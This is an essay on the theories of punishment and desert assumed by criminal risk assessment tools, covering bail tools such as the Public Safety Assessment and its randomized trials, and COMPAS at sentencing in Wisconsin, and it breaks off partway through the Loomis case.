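# Which theory of desert do risk assessment and sentencing tools assume?

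## Theories of punishment and where a decision tool can contain one

Courts, parole boards and prisons use risk assessment tools to help decide who stays in jail before trial, how severe a sentence should be and who may leave prison early. These tools are formulas or statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested or reconvicted, or to miss a court date. American parole officials already used behavioral forecasts in the 1920s, and *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of algorithmic tools in use worldwide at more than 200. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) points out that most of the tools sentencing courts use are checklists. An official enters facts such as the person's age and number of earlier convictions, and the formula assigns points to each. The total places the person among past offenders with similar totals,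 whose rate of reoffending the designers know.

Anyone who uses such a tool to decide how to punish needs some idea of what punishment is for, and philosophers have several incompatible answers. One family of theories rests on desert, meaning what a person merits because of what they did and how far they are to blame. Another rests on the good that punishment does, above all by preventing crime. Critics charge that the tools assume a crime-prevention theory and push desert and rehabilitation aside. Testing that charge requires knowing what a judge should do under each theory and what it could mean for a points table to assume one.

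### One burglary and six theories

Take an invented case. A man of twenty-two forces the back door of an empty house on a weekday afternoon and leaves with a laptop and some jewelry. He has two earlier convictions for burglary, no job and a dependence on amphetamines. A risk tool gives him a 50 percent chance of rearrest within two years. The law allows the judge anything from unpaid work to ten years in prison. (The sentences below are invented too, and only their differences matter.)

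Retributivism is the view that desert justifies punishment. A judge who holds the act-based form considers the burglary and the man's state of mind when he committed it. Van Ginneken (2019), in *The Use of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, gives the usual formula that severity should correspond to the seriousness of the offense, which comprises harm and culpability. Nobody was home and the loss was modest, so the harm is fairly low. The man planned the break-in, which raises his culpability, but his dependence may lower it if it weakened his control over what he did. The judge might decide on nine months. The 50 percent figure does not affect this sentence because it concerns crimes that have not happened. Retributivists disagree about whether the two earlier convictions should affect it.

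According to character-based retributivism, the man deserves punishment for the kind of person his burglary shows him to be. His earlier convictions count for a lot on this view, because they suggest that the third burglary was not a lapse, and he might deserve two years. Kant's remark that punishment should be in proportion to a criminal's "inner viciousness" is close to this view, although he also insisted that only a crime can make anyone liable to punishment. Few legal systems would openly endorse the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) observes that modern liberal criminal law purports to censure acts and omissions, not flaws of character. The view is still relevant here because many risk scores draw on earlier offenses, drug use, friends and attitudes, a list that reads more like a description of a person's character than of an act.

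Consequentialists about punishment hold that its good effects, above all less crime, justify it. They differ over how those effects come about. A judge who sentences a burglar to deter others has to consider how far a longer term would discourage them, and the burglar's own 50 percent risk of reoffending is close to irrelevant. A long term achieves nothing if would-be burglars know nothing about sentence lengths, but if they follow the local news, a four-year sentence meant as an example might prevent enough burglaries to justify it. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what retributivists dislike in this reasoning. A man convicted of rape has since become too ill to reoffend. The judge could secretly let him live at ease on a tropical island, provided that he regularly poses on video in prison clothes so that everyone else believes he is suffering. The sentence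 would still deter others, but many people think it unjust, and if they are right, desert matters in itself.

Incapacitation means preventing crime by confining the person who might commit it, so the 50 percent is the most important fact in the file. The judge compares the burglaries that each extra year of prison would prevent with the cost of that year, and might settle on five years. The idea drew attention in 1982 with a RAND Corporation study by Greenwood and Abrahamse, which Van Ginneken describes. They surveyed prisoners convicted of robbery and burglary, found the traits that went with frequent offending, and advocated a formula to pick out high-rate offenders for confinement. The policy became known as selective incapacitation, and it was aimed at people like the man in this case.

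Rehabilitation means changing a person or their circumstances so that they no longer offend. The drug dependence and lack of work, which mattered little to the judge who wanted to deter, now matter most. The sentence might be eighteen months of supervised treatment without prison, or an open-ended term that lasts until the man has reformed, which could be much longer than he deserves. Open-ended terms were common in the 1950s and 1960s, when parole boards decided whether a prisoner had changed. The aim survives in a more modest form. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) describes an approach in which judges choose a sentence for the programs it makes possible.

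Censure theories hold that punishment expresses blame and that this is a large part of what justifies it. Antony Duff defends a communicative version, in which hardship should press the offender to face the wrong, repent of it and make a kind of apology, and its severity must fit the wrong. Two hundred hours of unpaid work might do this better than prison. Critics reply that words alone could convey the message, and that the idea of a message doesn't explain why worse crimes should bring heavier burdens. A risk score fits poorly into such an exchange, because telling an offender that half of the people with a similar profile are arrested again doesn't blame him for anything.

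### Limits, amounts and aims

Retributivism has a positive and a negative form. In the positive form, desert is a reason to punish. Michael Moore, whose version critics usually have in mind, holds that an offender's moral desert is a sufficient reason to punish, though other goods can outweigh it. Under the negative form, the state may not punish the innocent or punish anyone more than they deserve, but the reason to punish must come from some other aim. A negative retributivist could therefore give the burglar treatment instead of prison if prison would do no good, whereas Moore would still see the burglar's desert as a reason to punish him.

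Proportionality, the match between the severity of punishment and the seriousness of the offense, also has two forms. Ordinal proportionality ranks cases, so that burglars get more punishment than shoplifters, and two equally blameworthy burglars get the same. Cardinal proportionality fixes amounts, so that a particular burglary merits nine months rather than nine weeks or nine years. Cardinal amounts are notoriously hard to derive, while ordinal claims are easier to make. Risk scores conflict directly with ordinal proportionality when two men who deserve equal punishment for identical burglaries serve different terms because their scores differ.

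Van Ginneken counts the argument from ordinal proportionality among the most prominent criticisms of sentencing by risk, but it may be weaker than it looks. Ryberg argues that even a retributive framework can accommodate some differences in punishment between equally serious crimes, and the legal scholar Christopher Lewis classes the argument as inconclusive. Limiting retributivism also allows such differences, since desert sets only a range of permissible sentences and other aims may determine the sentence within it. Slobogin (2021) proposes a preventive regime of this kind.

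The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how one person can consistently draw on both families of theory. He separated the general justifying aim of punishment, which is the reason for having the institution, from its distribution, which concerns who may be punished and how much. Hart held that the aim is prevention but that fairness confines punishment to the guilty. The distinction matters for decision tools, which nearly always bear on distribution, since officials use them to choose among individual prisoners. A legislature that defends prisons as a means of preventing crime would still need a separate argument for making each prisoner's term depend on a forecast about that prisoner.

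The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension in negative retributivism. If desert sets the upper limit on punishment, the offender must deserve punishment up to that limit, and saying that people deserve something ordinarily means that there is a reason to give it to them. Negative retributivists deny that there is any such reason. On this view, they would do better to call themselves consequentialists who accept a side constraint. The constraint matters more than the label for decision tools, because a sentencing scheme with a ceiling set by desert relies on a claim about desert even if all its reasons for punishing concern the future.

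### When there is no theory of desert to find

Consequentialism is a theory of punishment but not of desert. Someone who wants a burglar confined for five years to prevent burglaries need not think he deserves five years, or anything at all. So the answer to which theory of desert a tool assumes can be "none", and that is the obvious answer for a formula that predicts missed court dates.

Less obviously, a tool, or the people who apply it, may treat risk as if it were desert. *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, by the psychologist John Monahan (2006), opens with the case of Victor Saldano, who was convicted of capital murder in Texas. At the penalty hearing, the jury had to decide whether Saldano would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. An expert witness for the state listed his Hispanic ethnicity among the factors that pointed to future danger, and the jury sentenced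 him to death. Texas later confessed error over the use of race. The question put to the jury matters as much as the use of ethnicity, because it let a forecast help decide who would receive the law's most severe punishment. In his petition to the Supreme Court, Saldano asked whether ethnic background could ever be an "aggravating circumstance", a term of blame. Williamson reports in *As Congress Considers Sentencing Reform, What is the Role of Risk?* that Monahan and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem list conflating risk with blame among the current problems of risk assessment in sentencing.

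A tool can also copy the desert judgments of past judges. If a model learns to predict the sentences judges would pass, its predictions will reflect the past judges' beliefs about blame, along with their other aims and their prejudices, even if nobody has written down a theory of desert.

### What it means for a tool to contain a theory

A points table contains a theory of punishment if some choice in its design makes sense only if the theory is true. The theory is what would justify the choice, even if the designers never thought about it. Eaglin argues that designers often settle contested questions of sentencing policy without guidance from law, and that they have an interest in data that are cheap and easy to get. A designer may count arrests because arrest records were available. The choice still needs a justification before a court relies on it, and the theory to look for is the one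 that would provide it.

A design choice that several theories of punishment would justify doesn't show which theory a tool assumes. For example, Andrew von Hirsch, a leading desert theorist, wrote in *Doing Justice* (1976) that a record of earlier offenses bears on what an offender deserves as well as on the chance of another offense. A tool that counts convictions could therefore be based on desert or on preventing reoffending.

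When the US Sentencing Commission drafted the federal guidelines in the 1980s, it declined to choose between just deserts and crime control. It called the choice a "philosophical problem" but reasoned that in most cases either philosophy would lead to the same or similar sentences. On that view, the sentences would seldom show which philosophy produced them. Monahan calls this treatment facile and cites Paul Robinson, a former member of the commission, who replies that desert and dangerousness commonly diverge, so a system can advance one only by sacrificing the other. The burglary suggests that Robinson is right, since nine months and five years are not similar sentences.

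Monahan then infers a theory of punishment from guidelines that don't state one. Under these guidelines, race, sex and socioeconomic status are irrelevant to the sentence, and education, employment, age and drug abuse are not ordinarily relevant, but criminal history counts. Almost all the excluded factors could help predict violence, so a commission that cared only about crime control would have had little reason to exclude them. Monahan concludes that a concern for just deserts limits which facts may count. This inference is stronger for education and employment than for race, because equality law is enough to explain the exclusion of race but not of the other two.

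### Five places to look

The target variable is the recorded outcome that designers build a tool to predict, such as rearrest within two years. No future event can measure what a past act deserves, so a target of this kind suggests that the tool's aim is prevention, though the form of prevention depends on the outcome chosen. The designers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a Canadian tool, aimed to predict at least one further act of criminal violence. Other tools predict any rearrest, or a breach of parole rules. Van Ginneken warns that such records partly reflect what police and probation officers do, and that high risk is not the same as great danger, since many writers define dangerousness as a combination of likelihood and harm.

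A tool can rest on a prevention theory and still serve it badly if it ignores how serious the predicted offence is. Suppose a theft from a shop does one unit of harm and a serious assault does fifty. A person with a 60 percent chance of shoplifting then has an expected harm of 0.6, and a person with a 5 percent chance of committing a serious assault has an expected harm of 2.5. A tool that predicts any rearrest ranks the first person as a much higher risk. A consequentialist should object to that ranking as strongly as a retributivist would.

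A tool's inputs reveal more about the theory of punishment it contains. The statisticians Berk and Bleich, quoted by Greene and colleagues, say that a model can include shoe size if it predicts reoffending, and that the reason it does so doesn't matter. They are right if the only purpose of punishment is prevention. A retributivist cannot agree, and Van Ginneken quotes Michael Tonry's protest that it is unethical to apportion punishment by traits for which nobody can coherently hold the offender responsible. Monahan argues that at sentencing, where blame is central, courts may use only risk factors that reflect the extent or seriousness of earlier crimes. In the civil commitment of people with serious mental disorders, where blame plays no part, he accepts any valid predictor except race or ethnicity. Age could therefore be acceptable in a commitment hearing but not at sentencing, even if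 it predicted equally well in both.

The balance between static factors, which a person cannot change, and dynamic factors, which they can, is another clue to the theory a tool assumes. The Static-99, a widely used tool for sexual offending, has ten items, including age and offense history. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised has 54 items in ten areas, including work, companions, leisure and drug problems. Van Ginneken reports that static items predict better and that assessors score them more consistently. A designer who wanted only a forecast would therefore have little reason to ask about leisure. The question makes sense if someone intends to address the problems it reveals, which assumes a theory that gives rehabilitation a place.

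The threshold is the score or probability above which officials treat a person differently. With a higher threshold, officials confine fewer people who would not have offended, but fail to confine more people who go on to offend. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is compared with the other. Greene and colleagues write that utilitarians generally accept more wrongful confinement in return for more safety.

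Virginia has set risk cutoffs in two different ways. Its law on sexually violent predators names an instrument and the score a person must reach before commitment proceedings go further, as Skeem and Monahan (2011) note in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*. For certain drug and property offenders, the state's sentencing commission chose the cutoff that would keep a quarter of them out of state prison, according to Garrett and Monahan (2019) in *Assessing Risk*. The commission based that cutoff on a goal for the prison population rather than a judgment about how much risk would justify imprisonment.

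The decision rule is the law, table or habit that turns a score into an action. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance gives a sample for pretrial hearings, a grid that combines the defendant's risk with the severity of the charge. Severity may be included because a grave charge suggests graver harm if the forecast comes true, or because the drafters felt that people facing grave charges have less claim to be at home. The grid is compatible with both reasons. The cells for a serious charge and a negligible risk of any kind can help distinguish them. If the rule is detention even there, prevention does not explain it and something like desert does, although desert would be a strange basis for detention before any conviction.

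What a tool leaves out is the hardest place to read. Risk scores commonly omit motive, provocation, remorse and the harm to the victim, all of which matter to blame. The omission might reflect a theory on which blame is irrelevant, or a division of labor in which the judge supplies it. (Critics say that the number then crowds out the rest, the effect called displacement, but that is a claim about the people who read scores and takes experiments to settle.)

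Risk estimates also omit the likely effect of a particular sentence on reoffending, as Van Ginneken points out. One offender may have a 60 percent chance of rearrest whatever the court does, while another has a 40 percent chance under ordinary probation and a 20 percent chance with drug treatment. A risk score would rank the first offender higher, but a judge who has one treatment place and aims only to reduce crime should give it to the second. Consequentialism requires comparing the likely effects of different sentences, which a single probability cannot show.

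### One score, several uses

A score often comes without a decision rule, so the same score can serve different purposes. Suppose three states use the same formula and inputs, and the burglar scores 50 percent in each. In one, the judge adds two years to his sentence because the score is above a statutory cutoff, which makes sense as incapacitation. In another, the probation service places him in an intensive drug program because its policy is to spend most on people at higher risk, which makes sense as rehabilitation. In the third, a law allows early release for the less risky half of the state's imprisoned burglars, and he is released because most of the others score 60 or 70. His release could come from a concern to save money on confinement that prevents little crime, or from a belief that he has already served as much as he deserves.

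These uses occur in practice. Eaglin cites Monahan and Skeem, who say that risk can affect how long a sentence is, whether an offender avoids prison, and which interventions accompany the sentence. Eaglin also quotes their remark that tools differ in "the sentencing goal they are meant to fulfill" and in how much they emphasize changeable risk factors. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) find much the same roles in American law, where statutes and regulations increasingly require risk assessment to inform the imprisonment of higher-risk offenders, the release of lower-risk ones, and the order in which people receive treatment. Tonry (2014), in *Legal and Ethical Issues in the Prediction of Recidivism*, adds decisions about parole, custody level, and intensity of supervision.

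Depending on the model, a high score can be a reason to punish a person more severely or to help them. In the risk-need-responsivity model, which underlies many of the newer tools, high risk is a reason to offer a person more help, and low risk is a reason to leave them alone, since treatment may harm low-risk people. *Risk Redux* (Monahan and Skeem, 2013) accordingly separates risk from "criminogenic needs", the problems whose treatment is supposed to lower the risk.

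Defenders of the tools have a fair reply to the charge that the tools assume a crime-prevention theory. The assumption may belong to the legislature that wrote the decision rule, and may not appear in the formula itself. The score is still not neutral, because a score built from static factors can support a decision to hold or release someone but gives a treatment officer nothing to work on. Designers also know that their tools have purposes. Skeem and Lowenkamp record that Lowenkamp advises against using the PCRA, a risk tool from the federal courts, for sentencing or release decisions without further research, because it was not designed for them.

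The score often includes part of the decision rule. Many judges see a word such as "low" or "high" instead of a probability, and Eaglin observes that whoever draws those categories is answering a policy question about how much risk society should tolerate. Greene and colleagues describe the Iowa case of *State v. Gordon*, in which a tool with three categories rated Gordon a high risk for another sexual offense and a tool with five categories rated Gordon an average risk. A judge with only one of those reports would have received somebody else's threshold along with the forecast, and could not have told from the label where that threshold lay.

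## Bail: risk scores for people who have not been convicted

A tool that ignores desert is easiest to defend at the bail stage, when no court has yet found that the person arrested did anything wrong. Soon after the arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial, must first deposit cash bail with the court, or must stay in jail.

### Why desert should wait for the verdict

Suppose the police arrest the burglar from the invented case on the evening of the break-in. If he did it, a positive retributivist can say that he has deserved punishment from the moment he forced the door. But the bail judge has only a charge and a police officer's account, because the court has not yet held the trial that would establish what he did and how far he is to blame. A negative retributivist would add that the state may not punish anyone whose guilt it has not established. A judge who keeps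 him in jail because burglary is a nasty crime punishes him for something nobody has proved he did.

American law avoids the problem by not classifying pretrial detention as punishment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets federal courts detain people facing certain serious charges if the government shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and a court detained him as a danger to the community. The appeals court struck down this part of the act, reasoning that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not what they might do. It would have accepted detention to prevent flight, because that brings the accused to trial.

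The Supreme Court reversed the decision and called the detention "regulatory, not penal". Under its test, a court first asks whether Congress meant to punish. If not, the court asks whether the detention has another purpose and whether it is excessive in relation to that purpose. Congress wanted to prevent crimes by people on release, and the majority found that the means were not excessive because the act covered only grave charges, required a prompt hearing, and kept detainees apart from convicts where practicable. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the majority had merely relabeled punishment as regulation.

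This test involves a kind of proportionality, but it compares the detention with the danger and leaves out blame. The court also declined to say when a long detention would become punitive. If its classification is right, a bail tool assumes no theory of desert or punishment, but if Marshall was right, the same tool is used for selective incapacitation of people whom the law presumes innocent.

### The Public Safety Assessment

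The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. *How the PSA Works* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports the tool, lists nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The burglar's age and two convictions would raise his scores, but his unemployment and amphetamine use would not affect them.

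Little in this list measures blame for the current offense. The formula records only whether the charge is violent, so murder and minor assault count the same. One item gives extra weight to a violent charge against someone aged twenty or younger, although sentencing judges often treat youth as a reason to blame a person less.

The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Separate results matter because jurisdictions permit bail decisions to serve different aims. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Reduces Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports that New York judges may consider what it takes to bring a defendant back to court but may not directly consider dangerousness. A New York judge could use the score for missing court and disregard the other two results, but could not do so with a tool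 that merged them.

The PSA's formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn the scores into release conditions. Older documents call this table the Decision Making Framework, and newer ones call it the Release Conditions Matrix. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who use the PSA, reports that courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the table's recommendations together, and that their choices usually reflect local policy goals, values, statutes and resources. A score of 4 for new arrests could therefore lead to a monthly check-in in one county and cash bail in the next.

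Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against punitive release decisions, but the formula does not prevent them. A county that wanted to be hard on people accused of sexual offenses could write stricter conditions for them into its table at every risk level.

### Where to draw the line

Let D be the cost of detaining someone and H the cost of the harm that the person might do if released. Let p be the probability of that harm. Detention costs D for certain, while release costs p × H on average. A judge who wants the lower expected cost should detain when p × H is greater than D, which means when

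p > D/H.

A risk score provides p but not D or H. The cost of detention includes the jail's expenses, the detainee's lost wages and whatever moral weight people give to locking up someone who may be innocent.

In a hypothetical example with 200 arrestees and two counties, one county judges that a new crime does four times as much harm as a detention, so its threshold for detention is 25 percent. The other judges that a new crime does only twice as much harm as a detention, so its threshold is 50 percent.

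| Chance of rearrest if released | People | Expected rearrests | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | release | release |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | release | release |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | detain | release |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | detain | release |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | detain | detain |

Both counties use the same scores, but the first jails 60 people and the second jails 10. Of the 50 people whom only the first county jails, about 17 would be rearrested if released and about 33 would not. The counties agree on these numbers but disagree about whether preventing about 17 rearrests justifies detaining 50 people.

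The formula counts D for everyone whom the court detains. Suppose a county counts D only when the person would not have offended. Each detention then counts for (1 − p) × D on average, and the threshold falls to D/(D + H). For the county that sets H at twice D, the threshold drops from 50 percent to 33 percent, and the twenty people at 40 percent go to jail too. A consequentialist has no obvious reason to make this change, since a cell is just as unpleasant and expensive when its occupant would have offended. The change makes more sense if people forfeit their claim to liberty through crimes they would have committed, which is close to saying that they deserve detention for something that has not happened. Researchers who grade bail decisions by their error rate do the same thing, usually for convenience. They count a detention as correct, and so leave out D, whenever release would have led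 to a rearrest.

### What happened in New York and Kentucky

The best-known case for prediction at bail is a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on several years of New York City arrests and compared its choices with the judges'. They knew how defendants behaved only if they had been released, so they relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random and on some judges being more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges released, had the model choose which of them to detain, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

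In one simulation, the model cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed appearances. The simulation used this measure because missing court was the risk New York law told judges to consider.

Kleinberg and colleagues warned that such comparisons can mislead if judges have aims that the model leaves out, a problem they call omitted payoff bias. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have wanted to save the defendant's job. They checked violent crime and racial disparities and found that the model could improve on the judges there too, but they could not check every aim. A model that omits the defendant's livelihood leaves out a real harm of detention, whereas a judge's wish to punish should never have affected the decision in the first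 place.

There is some evidence that judges give the current charge too much weight as a sign of risk. Cass Sunstein's *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), drawing on this research, calls this "current offense bias". It could be a plain forecasting error, or judges could be blaming the defendant while believing they are predicting risk. We can't tell which from the bail records alone. Other work also finds forecasting errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

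In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Release without money bail became the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from it. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed the kind of bail they set quite sharply, but the share of defendants released rose only a little, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial went up slightly. The study compares periods before and after the law, so its evidence is weaker than an experiment's, but the gains predicted by the New York simulation, which assumed that judges would follow the model, did not appear.

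### The randomized trials

Unlike Kentucky, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the assignment relied on case numbers, which a court employee gave out in sequence. The law required commissioners to consider the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, along with factors such as ties to the community.

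Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond, meaning release without a deposit, when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference came from more people getting cash bail of $500 or less. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of the cases with the PSA and 27 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

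The same team offers two tentative explanations. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores, so the formula may not have sorted defendants well in this county. The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. The team estimates that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but behave under, say, low cash bail.

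That estimate changes the threshold, because the rule p > D/H assumes that the intervention prevents the harm. This is roughly true of detention but not of cash bail. If bail lowers the chance of harm from p to q, it is worth imposing only when (p − q) × H exceeds the burden it imposes. If one person in twenty responds to bail, the harm prevented must on average be more than twenty times as great as that burden. A score for p cannot show who will respond, just as it cannot show which offenders would benefit from treatment.

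*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants into four groups. "Safe" people would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, and "preventable" people would avoid it only with cash bail. "Hopeless" people would be rearrested either way, and "backlash" people only if the judge imposed cash bail. A risk score cannot distinguish the preventable from the hopeless, because both would be rearrested if released without cash bail.

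The latest analysis of the Dane County trial is less favorable to the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the PSA recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. The paper's 2024 preprint (Ben-Michael and colleagues) reports that in 943 cases decided without the PSA, the official released 195 people for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and imposed bail on 89 for whom it would have recommended release.

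In Utah, the PSA's recommendations were milder than the judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues analyzed a similar trial in four counties there, with 9,855 cases. A judge made the first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. When the recommendation was release without bail, judges who had not seen it still imposed cash bail in about 80 percent of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in about 72 percent. The scores come from the same formula as in Wisconsin, but the tables and judges differ enough that the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Wisconsin and milder in Utah. How severe the PSA is therefore depends on the county.

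In trials of this kind, the estimated effect of a score may depend on how judges respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) tests this by reassigning Dane County cases to simulated judges with different biases in how they respond, and measuring how far the estimated effect of the PSA shifts. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would produce the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, came four years later, too late to inform that decision.

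Newer evaluations cover packages of reforms. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) studied New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, which adopted the PSA alongside diversion programs and other measures. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) summarizes the result as evidence that using jail less can strengthen public safety. That is encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the PSA.

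### The case for a purely preventive tool

If prevention is the only lawful reason to detain someone, a bail tool should measure only risk. This answers the charge that such tools disregard desert. Remorse, motive and the wickedness of the alleged act don't belong in a bail score, so a retributivist should want a formula that omits them.

The argument supports less than its defenders may hope, because the law treats different kinds of prevention differently. Federal courts may detain people to prevent crime, but New York judges may act only to ensure that a defendant returns to court. Davis Vanguard reports that the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, found that New York's reform raised release rates with no corresponding rise in overall recidivism, but with higher recidivism in a high-risk subgroup. A tool that predicted new crimes might identify some of these people, but under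 New York's rule a judge could not lawfully detain them on that ground.

Prevention also does not explain why only arrested people face detention. If two neighbors each have a 40 percent chance of committing a crime in the next six months, and the police arrested one of them this morning for shoplifting, a purely preventive theory would detain both or neither. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson makes this argument in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) and concludes that the state may not restrain a defendant for dangerousness if it could not restrain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. One reply is that the arrest gives the court authority over the defendant and an interest in finishing the case, but this justifies measures against flight much better than measures against crime. If the arrest matters because the person has probably done something wrong, the court is making a judgment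 close to one of desert before the trial.

### Detention as punishment in practice

Someone in jail awaiting trial on a minor charge may get out sooner by pleading guilty. Suppose a woman has spent thirty days in jail awaiting trial for theft, and the prosecutor offers a sentence of thirty days. If she pleads guilty, the court counts the days she has served and she goes home that afternoon, but if she insists that she is innocent, she stays in jail until the trial.

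Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, measured the effects of detention in Philadelphia and Miami, where defendants were assigned more or less by chance to bail judges who differed in how readily they detained people. Release lowered the probability of conviction by about 14 percentage points for defendants whose release depended on which judge they drew, mostly because fewer pleaded guilty. *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, also reports fewer convictions, and more acquittals and dismissals, after Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, made that change, although other changes over the same years may have contributed.

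A bail score can therefore affect who gets punished. Suppose two people are charged with identical thefts on equally strong evidence, and the court releases the one with a low score and jails the one with a high score. The jailed defendant is now more likely to be convicted, even though the score was not evidence that either of them committed the theft. Some of the extra convictions will be of guilty people who might otherwise have escaped conviction, and a positive retributivist could welcome those. But the pressure to plead guilty also leads some innocent people to do so, and negative retributivism forbids punishing the innocent above all.

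Credit for time served is weaker evidence that detention is punishment, because a court may subtract the days only because it would be unfair to make someone serve them twice. Still, the court is counting a day in jail as a day of the sentence, and a defendant who is acquitted usually gets nothing for that time.

Defenders of *Salerno* can answer that the legal test depends on the purpose of detention and that guilty pleas are a side effect. That may settle the constitutional classification, but the side effect still counts among the harms of detention. If the county with the 25 percent threshold decided that pressured pleas made each detention twice as harmful as it had assumed, its threshold would rise to 50 percent, and 50 of its 60 detainees would be released with their risk scores unchanged.

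## Wisconsin: COMPAS risk scores at sentencing

After a conviction, there is no longer a reason to keep desert out of the decision. Once the burglar from the invented case has pleaded guilty, the court may punish him, and it can weigh his risk score against the seriousness of the burglary when it sets the sentence. The two best-known cases of this come from Wisconsin and involve COMPAS, a tool that a private company built for purposes other than sentencing.

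### From treatment plans to presentence reports

The company Northpointe released COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998 for prison and probation staff. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, had founded the company in 1989. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), describes a set of 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff answer the rest from criminal records. One part of the resulting report predicts reoffending, with separate scores from one to ten for misconduct before trial, new crimes in general and violent crimes. The other part rates nearly two dozen problems that staff might address, such as substance abuse and unstable housing.

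Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. One of its officials, Jared Hoy, described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which staff could use the scores at every decision point. One of those points was sentencing. After a felony conviction, the department prepares a presentence report on the defendant's background for the judge, and it began attaching the COMPAS results. The report warned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether the offender went to prison, both of which the judge had to decide.

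### Paul Zilly's extra six months

In February 2013 Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker, came before Judge James Babler in Barron County for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. He had long struggled with methamphetamine and had relapsed before the thefts. The prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in the county jail followed by supervision. COMPAS rated Zilly at high risk of violence and medium risk of reoffending in general. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal, and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

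A public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts, although he had gradually become less opposed to its use there. In November Babler cut the prison term to eighteen months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

By Judge Babler's account, the score added about six months to Zilly's sentence. That figure is rough, because he was reconstructing his reasoning nine months later. The gap between the plea deal and eighteen months had other causes. It is hard to find a desert-based reason for any of the six months the score added. The possibility that Zilly would later become violent did not make his theft worse. His drug habit might even have made him less blameworthy, and the staff who were supposed to use COMPAS would have seen it as a reason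 to offer treatment.

### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three counts, but under Wisconsin law the judge could still take them into account. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its risk scores. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

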